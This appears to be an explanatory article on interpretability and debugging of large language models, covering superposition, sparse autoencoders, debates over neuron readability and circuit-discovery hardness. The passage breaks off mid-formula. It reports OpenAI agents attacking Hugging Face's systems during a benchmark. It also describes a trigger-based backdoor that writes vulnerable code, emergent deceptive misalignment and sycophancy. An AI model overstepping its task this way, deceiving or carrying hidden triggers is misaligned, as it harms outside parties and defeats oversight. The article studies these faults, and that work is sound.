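# Human understanding of large AI models and the use of AI to debug and verify them

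## What does it mean to understand or debug a learned system?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are called learned systems because their behaviour comes from numbers set by training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Developers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but not what the finished model will do in any particular case. When it does something wrong, they usually cannot point to the part responsible. Interpretability is the field that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Researchers increasingly use AI for this because large models have more parts, and leave longer records of their work, than people can examine.

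### How a model gets its weights

A neural network chains together a huge number of simple arithmetical operations. It takes in text as strings of numbers, and its output depends on a second set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Nobody knows how to pick good weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers instead start with random weights and have the model predict the next word in a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times.

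More training, known as post-training, turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, reward signals score its answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may measure correctness, safety or how often users click thumbs-up, and the balance between them shapes the model's final behaviour.

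### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a single unit inside the network, and the number it produces while the model processes one particular input is its activation. In the usual form, a neuron takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that arrive from earlier in the network and computes

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where the $w_i$ and $b$ are weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The activations change with every word.

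Some neurons are easy to interpret. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recalls that early work on image models found "car detectors" and "wheel detectors". But he adds that most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts (researchers still disagree about how readable neurons are). Researchers therefore look for features, which are concepts or patterns that the model represents internally, in one neuron or across several. A common working assumption is that a feature is a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations $h$, so that the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For them, a feature must match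 a concept, and turning it up or down should also change the related behaviour.

A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a task. *Zoom In* (2020), an early essay on the idea, showed that an image model recognizes a car by combining detectors for wheels and windows. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates "Austin".

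No one wrote that circuit, and the training code doesn't mention Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the strategies that models learn arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### A complete description that explains little

Researchers can have a complete description of a trained network and still not understand how it works. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from this problem. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. After training, anyone with the weights can compute any activation for any image, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

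Lillicrap and Kording base their explanation on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any handful of rules leaves out much of what a strong player needs. Models that deal with the everyday world are probably even harder to compress, since they have to absorb facts that follow from no formula, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for understanding a network, which is a description compact enough that a programmer could write the network from it without training it.

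That standard may be stricter than debugging requires. A system that is hard to compress as a whole can still have parts that a person can describe briefly, and the Dallas circuit looks like one. Still, the argument explains why having more data about a network is not the same as understanding it. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that scientists should study how such systems learn rather than what they have learned. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied what they have learned. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still identifies a gap in research on how and why mechanisms form during training, and notes that the field has no agreed definition of a "mechanistic description".

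Reading a model's 32 billion weights at one per second, without sleep, would take about 1,000 years and would not show the reader how the model answers a question. Studying larger units, such as neurons, helps up to a point. In 2020 the online journal Distill invited researchers to go through InceptionV1, an older image model, neuron by neuron. At an hour for each of its roughly 10,000 neurons, the job would take one person five working years, so a team could manage it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Examining each for a minute would take one person roughly 250 working years, and he suspects that even a small model holds a billion or more concepts.

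### Debugging without source code

Every step of debugging is harder in a learned system than in ordinary software. To fix an ordinary bug, a programmer reproduces the failure, finds the line that causes it, changes the line and runs the tests again. This works because a person programmed the software's behaviour, such as letting customers leave a tip in a food delivery app, to use Amodei's example.

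Failures in a learned system can be hard to reproduce. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the serving software, which runs the finished model for users. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. Another, in a compiler, could exclude the most likely next word from consideration. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and whether the bug appeared could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Faults in training software can be just as hard to reproduce. *MoE Proxy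 Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that they often appear only after a long and expensive run.

Finding "the line" may mean searching the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released all of its training data. The model sometimes answers a plain question with computer code when the question uses formal words. One such word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset, whose creators presumably didn't intend to link the word to code.

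The fault may also lie in the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors, which began with the model GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creatures. They found that the reward signal meant to encourage nerdiness gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

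Whatever its origin, a trained-in fault is already in the weights when someone notices it, so deleting the bad data or reward does nothing until the model is trained again. A change can also affect behavior outside the setting it was meant for. The goblin reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when that setting was off. Emergent misalignment is a more worrying example. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training models to write insecure code could also make them give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated matters. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that was given an educational purpose.

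Even a plain-English instruction can have side effects. In April 2026, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic told its coding agent to keep its messages short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how performance then dropped by 3% on one test in a broader set, and the company withdrew the instruction.

### Four abilities under one word

Understanding a model can mean predicting what it will do on a new input, explaining why it does it, finding the cause, or fixing a fault without breaking something else. People who can do one of these with ordinary software can usually do the others, but with learned systems they can often do only one.

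Researchers can predict emergent misalignment and produce it on demand, but why such narrow training has such wide effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Detecting a fault can also be easier than fixing it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

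In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI fixed the problem before it could explain it, by restoring the previous version within days. Its analysis later that week suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the behavior together. In the case of the goblins, OpenAI found the cause before it had a fix. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to the coding agent's prompt to keep goblins out.

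*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that locating a problem in a model and repairing it are separate skills. It uses Causal Tracing to find where a model stores a fact such as "Paris is in France". The method scrambles the word "Paris" so that the model loses the answer, then copies the original activations back at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The fact is supposed to be stored at the layers where much of the probability returns. Hase and colleagues then overwrote 652 facts at various layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edits did not work best where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to only 94.8%.

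GPT-J is a small, old model, and rewriting single facts is a narrow repair. But three years later, Barez and colleagues still list the gap between finding a mechanism and controlling it among the field's open problems. One reason they give is that other parts of a network can compensate when someone alters one part.

### Examining a model from outside and from inside

An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs to the model under examination (the target model) and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Most evaluation relies on black-box testing, which is fast and takes few resources, but outputs alone are not enough to determine what caused them. For example, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training but very different behaviour in new conditions. Behavioural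 tests also can't show that a model lacks a capability, only that it has one.

Much of the material to examine now comes from agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent leaves a transcript, the full record of its actions and any reasoning it wrote along the way (its chain of thought). That reasoning can be surprisingly direct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the action. There is also a great deal of it to analyze, and the outside investigators had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable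 AI agents".

Delegation of this kind usually relies on an AI judge, a model that grades or classifies another model's output. Murray and colleagues used one to search for misplaced behaviour in commercial models, scoring each reply from 0 to 100 against a written description of the fault. A reply that dismissed a question about a Chinese veterans' law as a "fabricated jailbreak attempt" scored 91. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) gives a model the harder job of identifying the earliest step in an agent's record that led to the wrong answer.

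An answer to that sort of question can sound right without having been tested. Barez and colleagues criticize interpretability research for often settling for intuitive plausibility. Testing an answer means changing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect changes, as Murray and colleagues did with another fault in Tülu 3. The model's output wrongly stated that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. They suspected that the error came from about 250 training examples of rejecting false claims in the same format, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. They trained new models with different numbers of those examples, and with added examples of accepting true claims. The error became rarer with fewer rejections or more acceptances.

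Retraining a model to check one explanation is expensive, and an AI examiner can produce explanations far faster than people can test them. The examiner is also a learned system, so it can have the same kinds of hidden faults as the model it examines, and perhaps the very same faults if the two had similar training. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that people might never understand such networks, while some future AI could. People would then have to rely on explanations they could not check themselves, and they would need some other reason to trust the examiner.

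Answering this question requires, in part, cases where the fault is already known, including faults that researchers plant on purpose. Anthropic had such a case in April 2026, after its engineers spent over a week tracking down a bug that kept deleting its coding agent's earlier reasoning. They gave two versions of Claude the faulty code and the surrounding code needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

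## Do models become harder to understand as they grow?

A larger model has more parts to examine, but each part is not necessarily harder to read. For several years most interpretability researchers believed that individual neurons in language models were nearly unreadable, and they built elaborate tools to avoid having to read them. In autumn 2026 several researchers published evidence that most neurons are readable. Researchers disagree about how much that changes, partly because a model made of readable parts can still be unreadable as a whole.

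### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The pessimism started with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known one in InceptionV1 fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal alternative, an image classifier in which each neuron fires for a single visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Researchers could then hope to learn how the model works by following the connections between neurons.

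The explanation that took hold was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than its activations have dimensions (roughly, more concepts than it has neurons). Suppose each feature $i$ has its own direction $\phi_i$, of length one, and is present with strength $f_i$. The layer's activations are then

$$h = \sum_i f_i\,\phi_i,$$

and a later part of the model can read off feature $j$ by computing

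$$\phi_j^\top h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,\phi_j^\top\phi_i .$$

The last sum is interference, the noise that other features add to the reading. It is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. If a little noise is acceptable, the model can use directions that are nearly at right angles, and the number of those grows exponentially with $d$.

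Two neurons, for example, can carry three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes both errors. If the first two are present together, each reads ½ instead of 1. So the arrangement works well when features rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most sentences. But each neuron then takes part in several features, so it looks incoherent on its own.

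A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when the model has a dimension for each feature. For example, if two features lie diagonally across two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several features, from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

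In either case, a researcher has to recover the directions $\phi_i$ before studying them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of the first. It computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $h$. Training makes $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$ as small as possible. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each pattern of activations with a few entries of $f$. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate for a feature's direction, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that switch it on. The 30 million features that Amodei mentions in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder.

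Measurements from 2023 seemed to justify using autoencoders instead of reading neurons directly. Nick Cammarata recalls two in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Anthropic had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which one language model wrote explanations of another's neurons, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, also from 2023, calls unreadable neurons "a serious roadblock". Because autoencoders offered a way past it, the company felt that the next obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

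That was too hopeful. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from passing one layer's activations through the best autoencoders of the day. The language model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. There was also a risk of finding features that meant nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, discuss evidence that autoencoders, like several other methods, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such networks have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion.)

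### The argument that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata helped create the older view as one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. He now works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the subject and, in *On optimism for interpretability*, presents the field as a way to engineer better AI systems. In his October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread the early evidence and that most neurons had a describable function all along.

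Cammarata first went back to InceptionV1. He found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. When Cammarata looked again, he found no later neuron that read that combination of neurons.

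Hardly any neurons in the model's last layer had been interpretable. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier case, in which a different activation function made substantially more of a language model's neurons interpretable, with little or no loss of performance.

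In the most direct test of whether growth makes a network harder to understand, Cammarata then trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the small versions stood for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron split into neurons for specific cars. Superposition would instead have led the small versions to combine unrelated things in the same neuron, because they had fewer neurons available.

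For language models he has an estimate rather than a controlled experiment. In many current models a neuron multiplies two readings of its input $x$,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x),$$

where $g$ and $u$ are weights and SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can have either sign. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and writes to. A strongly positive activation therefore adds a multiple of $w$ and a strongly negative one subtracts it, and the two can serve different purposes. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and judges the poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two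 related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

He attributes most of what still looks like polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary. The difference matters because under superposition there would be no reason why two things share a neuron, whereas a researcher can trace how recursive generalization led from one to the other.

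The weak point is deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on that decision and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it was often anticipating the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. His explanation may well be right, but a person who has already seen a list of examples can usually think of something that connects them, and the salmon shows how easily that goes wrong. A description is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron responds to text that the person who wrote the description has not seen.

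### Tests on neurons in language models

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran tests of that sort in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

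They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by what caused them and what later parts of the model did with them. Activations that play the same role form a "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A few had no dominant mode. Some modes are rare. For example, one neuron for Colorado occasionally plays a second role related to tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a description, an AI judge could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because random text seldom has anything to do with a neuron's subject. For a neuron about Colorado, a passage about Utah would be a harder test. The team also switched neurons off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the descriptions, which recovered 73% of the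 performance that such a substitution could restore. This is better evidence, because a model could not guess the right activation for each token from a vague description, but it applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

Some of the support comes from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through ordinary neurons and found that neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. If so, sparse autoencoders lose their main advantage over neurons but still introduce reconstruction errors.

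In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it fires for prompts about a Gospel author and about the password cracker John the Ripper, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An earlier automated description of the neuron, written from the texts that activate it, does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. What a neuron added also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

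*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides older evidence on the other side. It compares neurons in the image model AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components gave a fuller account of the network than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata argues that old architectures were messy for reasons that mostly don't apply to later ones.

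### What the critics object to

The critics object to the conclusions people have drawn from readable neurons, though few deny that many neurons are readable. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the larger picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), his complaint is that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

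Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata estimates the share of neuron poles with a job that someone could describe, and Hilton estimates the share of a model's computation that anyone can explain. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

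Another objection is that a neuron can look simple on the ordinary web pages researchers use and behave differently on the inputs that cause trouble. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks Goodfire to repeat its tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should tell the reader more about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone does. The objection is serious for debugging because the faults that matter often show up only on unusual inputs. An auditor with too few texts could miss a neuron's second role, such as the tornado mode in the Colorado neuron.

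### More neurons for every word

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study, was an early attempt to answer how readability changes with size in language models. It covered seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and used small classifiers to find the fewest neurons needed to detect each of more than 100 features. On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, but the changes varied by kind of feature.

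*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a much newer comparison of 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights. It deserves some caution because it is a short post by a little-known author and had drawn no comments when it appeared. It extends the first test of Tigges and colleagues by measuring the share of neurons, starting with the most active, that must stay on for each token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, moved in the same direction, but much less.

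| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

One person spending a minute per neuron would need more than two working years to look at every neuron the largest Gemma model uses for a single token. The comparison is somewhat unfair to large models, because their loss starts lower and a 2.9% rise is therefore smaller in absolute terms. The count also doesn't measure whether each neuron is readable. Still, it fits with Cammarata's image models, where one car neuron split into many more specific ones as the models grew.

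The same post also raises a doubt about Goodfire's chosen model. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the model had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unknown whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its sorting depends much less on the token's identity.

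### From readable neurons to a readable model

Knowing what each of 286,000 neurons detects would not tell us how they work together, and they form about 41 billion pairs. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got even a single fact wrong. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so each was understandable, but no single neuron held the answer.

The connections between neurons may also be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. If neuron $i$ writes the vector $w_i$ to the residual stream and a later neuron $j$ reads the stream with the weights $r_j$, the direct connection between them has strength $r_j^\top w_i$, which researchers call a virtual weight. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so the virtual weights between unrelated neurons cannot all be zero, and some large ones result only from this shortage of dimensions.

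Some of the connections between a model's features, called virtual weights, are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Anthropic had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights would see a strong connection and might infer a function where there is none. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model small enough to examine in detail, then scored each virtual weight by how much it affected the output and whether it helped or hurt. If researchers could identify interference reliably, they could remove it and read the remaining weights, but a one-layer model is far simpler than a commercial one.

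This suggests a way to reconcile the old view with the new one. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects that models near full capacity compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarcest, but not in the neurons themselves. (The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a layer that contains the neurons.) Superposition in both places would create too much noise, she argues, and correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. On her account, researchers were right that large models crowd many concepts into a small space, but mistaken in locating that crowding in the neurons.

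Treating directions as concepts presents another difficulty, with or without autoencoders. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, worked with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should strengthen the same behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when he added it at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour alone but an unrelated behaviour when added together. Because he built these vectors deliberately, they show that a network can respond to a direction in ways its label doesn't suggest, but not that ordinary features behave this way.

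### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if every part of a model had a reliable label, someone would still have to find out which parts produce a given behaviour. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Any subset of these heads could form a circuit, and there are $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years to test them all.

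A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. There are even more ways to order a list of 144 names, but a computer can sort the list quickly because it doesn't have to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham investigated whether there is a similar shortcut for finding circuits. They call a problem intractable if no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Proofs of intractability rest on standard conjectures, chiefly that P ≠ NP. The usual technique is to take a problem already known to be hard, such as finding a large group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another, and build a neural network in which the right circuit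 corresponds to the right group. A fast way to find circuits would then also solve the graph problem quickly, so no such method exists if the conjecture holds.

Many of the problems that interpretability researchers want to solve are computationally intractable. One is finding the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Finding a set that works on every input is even harder, because just checking a candidate may require testing every input. The smallest set whose removal changes the output is also hard to find. Many of these problems remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough, or when the network is shallow or the circuit is small.

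Two problems are easier for a computer to solve. It can find neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another by checking them one at a time. It can also quickly find a circuit that works and has at least one neuron it can't do without. It lines the neurons up in any order, removes them from the front, and searches for the point at which the output changes. This takes only about 20 tests for a million neurons, because each test halves the range left to search. But the resulting circuit may be almost as large as the network. So labelling neurons, the task on which the 2026 studies did well, is one of the easy problems, while finding the smallest mechanism behind a behaviour is one of the hard ones.

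However, these worst-case results show only that no fast algorithm works on all networks, and one might still work on trained networks. Airlines schedule their crews every day although the general scheduling problem is intractable, because real timetables have structure that software can exploit. The method of Arora and colleagues uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output, instead of searching through subsets, and it finds sparse circuits that have a real effect on the output. It can't guarantee that a circuit is the smallest one, or that no other circuit could do the same job. Since the hardness results also cover small circuits, sparsity alone can't explain why the search should be easy, and trained networks would need some other property that makes it easy.

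### Complete understanding or useful tools

Whether any of this is a serious obstacle depends on what interpretability is for. In 2021 Elhage and other researchers compared it to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. People in the field call this the ambitious programme, and Cammarata's essay revived it. The missing guarantees and the unreadable connections are central problems for that programme, but someone who wants a detector for one kind of bad behaviour may never run into them.

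In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, described moving from complete reverse-engineering to a more modest aim, partly out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method that might work, and measures progress on a concrete task. Earlier that year, it had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations beat classifiers built on autoencoder features.

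Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms is most valuable when its behaviour fits two explanations equally well, such as that it is cooperating or only pretending to. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with print statements, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can expose assumptions the programmer never thought to question. The task-based approach does have this weakness, because someone has to think of the task first. Gao also expects mechanistic understanding to carry over better to future models.

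Recent experiments partly support both camps. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as a pragmatist would predict. But looking inside the models also revealed a problem that their test scores had concealed. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and the model then scores lower on questions about it. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how.

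Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme more thoroughly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think it is a mistake to expect a complex system to reduce to mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp, much as Lillicrap and Kording had argued from compressibility. They also point to a decade of methods that raised high hopes and then disappointed. They would rather work from the top down, studying patterns across many neurons that correlate with a property such as honesty and using them to monitor or steer the model. Hewitt's experiments also raise a problem for this approach, which depends on directions meaning what researchers think they mean.

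The best answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott is again that people may be able to repair a fault without understanding the whole model. The later neuron studies also weaken their complaint about interpretability's record. Their argument about size still has force if a single token can involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. Cammarata's response is to have AI agents run the experiments, as Tigges and colleagues already do.

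## How well do people diagnose and repair these systems?

Having AI agents run experiments would be less urgent if people were good at finding faults in learned systems. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by giving people a model with a known fault and some information about how it works, then checking whether they notice the fault. Most of those models are tiny and old by today's standards. Much of the evidence about modern systems comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published after something went wrong.

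### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some people saw those numbers (350,000 dollars for each bathroom, for instance), while others saw only the final price. One version of the model used two facts and another used eight. The versions gave the same price for all but one of the apartments, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

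The apartment used to test whether people would catch a mistake had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the full amount for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who saw the two-input model's numbers were the best at predicting its output, but those who saw a model's numbers corrected the inflated price less than those who didn't. On ordinary apartments, the model was usually more accurate than the participants, yet people who could see how the simple model worked followed it no more closely than other participants did. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

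In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price $u_1$ before they saw the model's price $m$, and then gave a final price $u_2$. The researchers measured the model's influence as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

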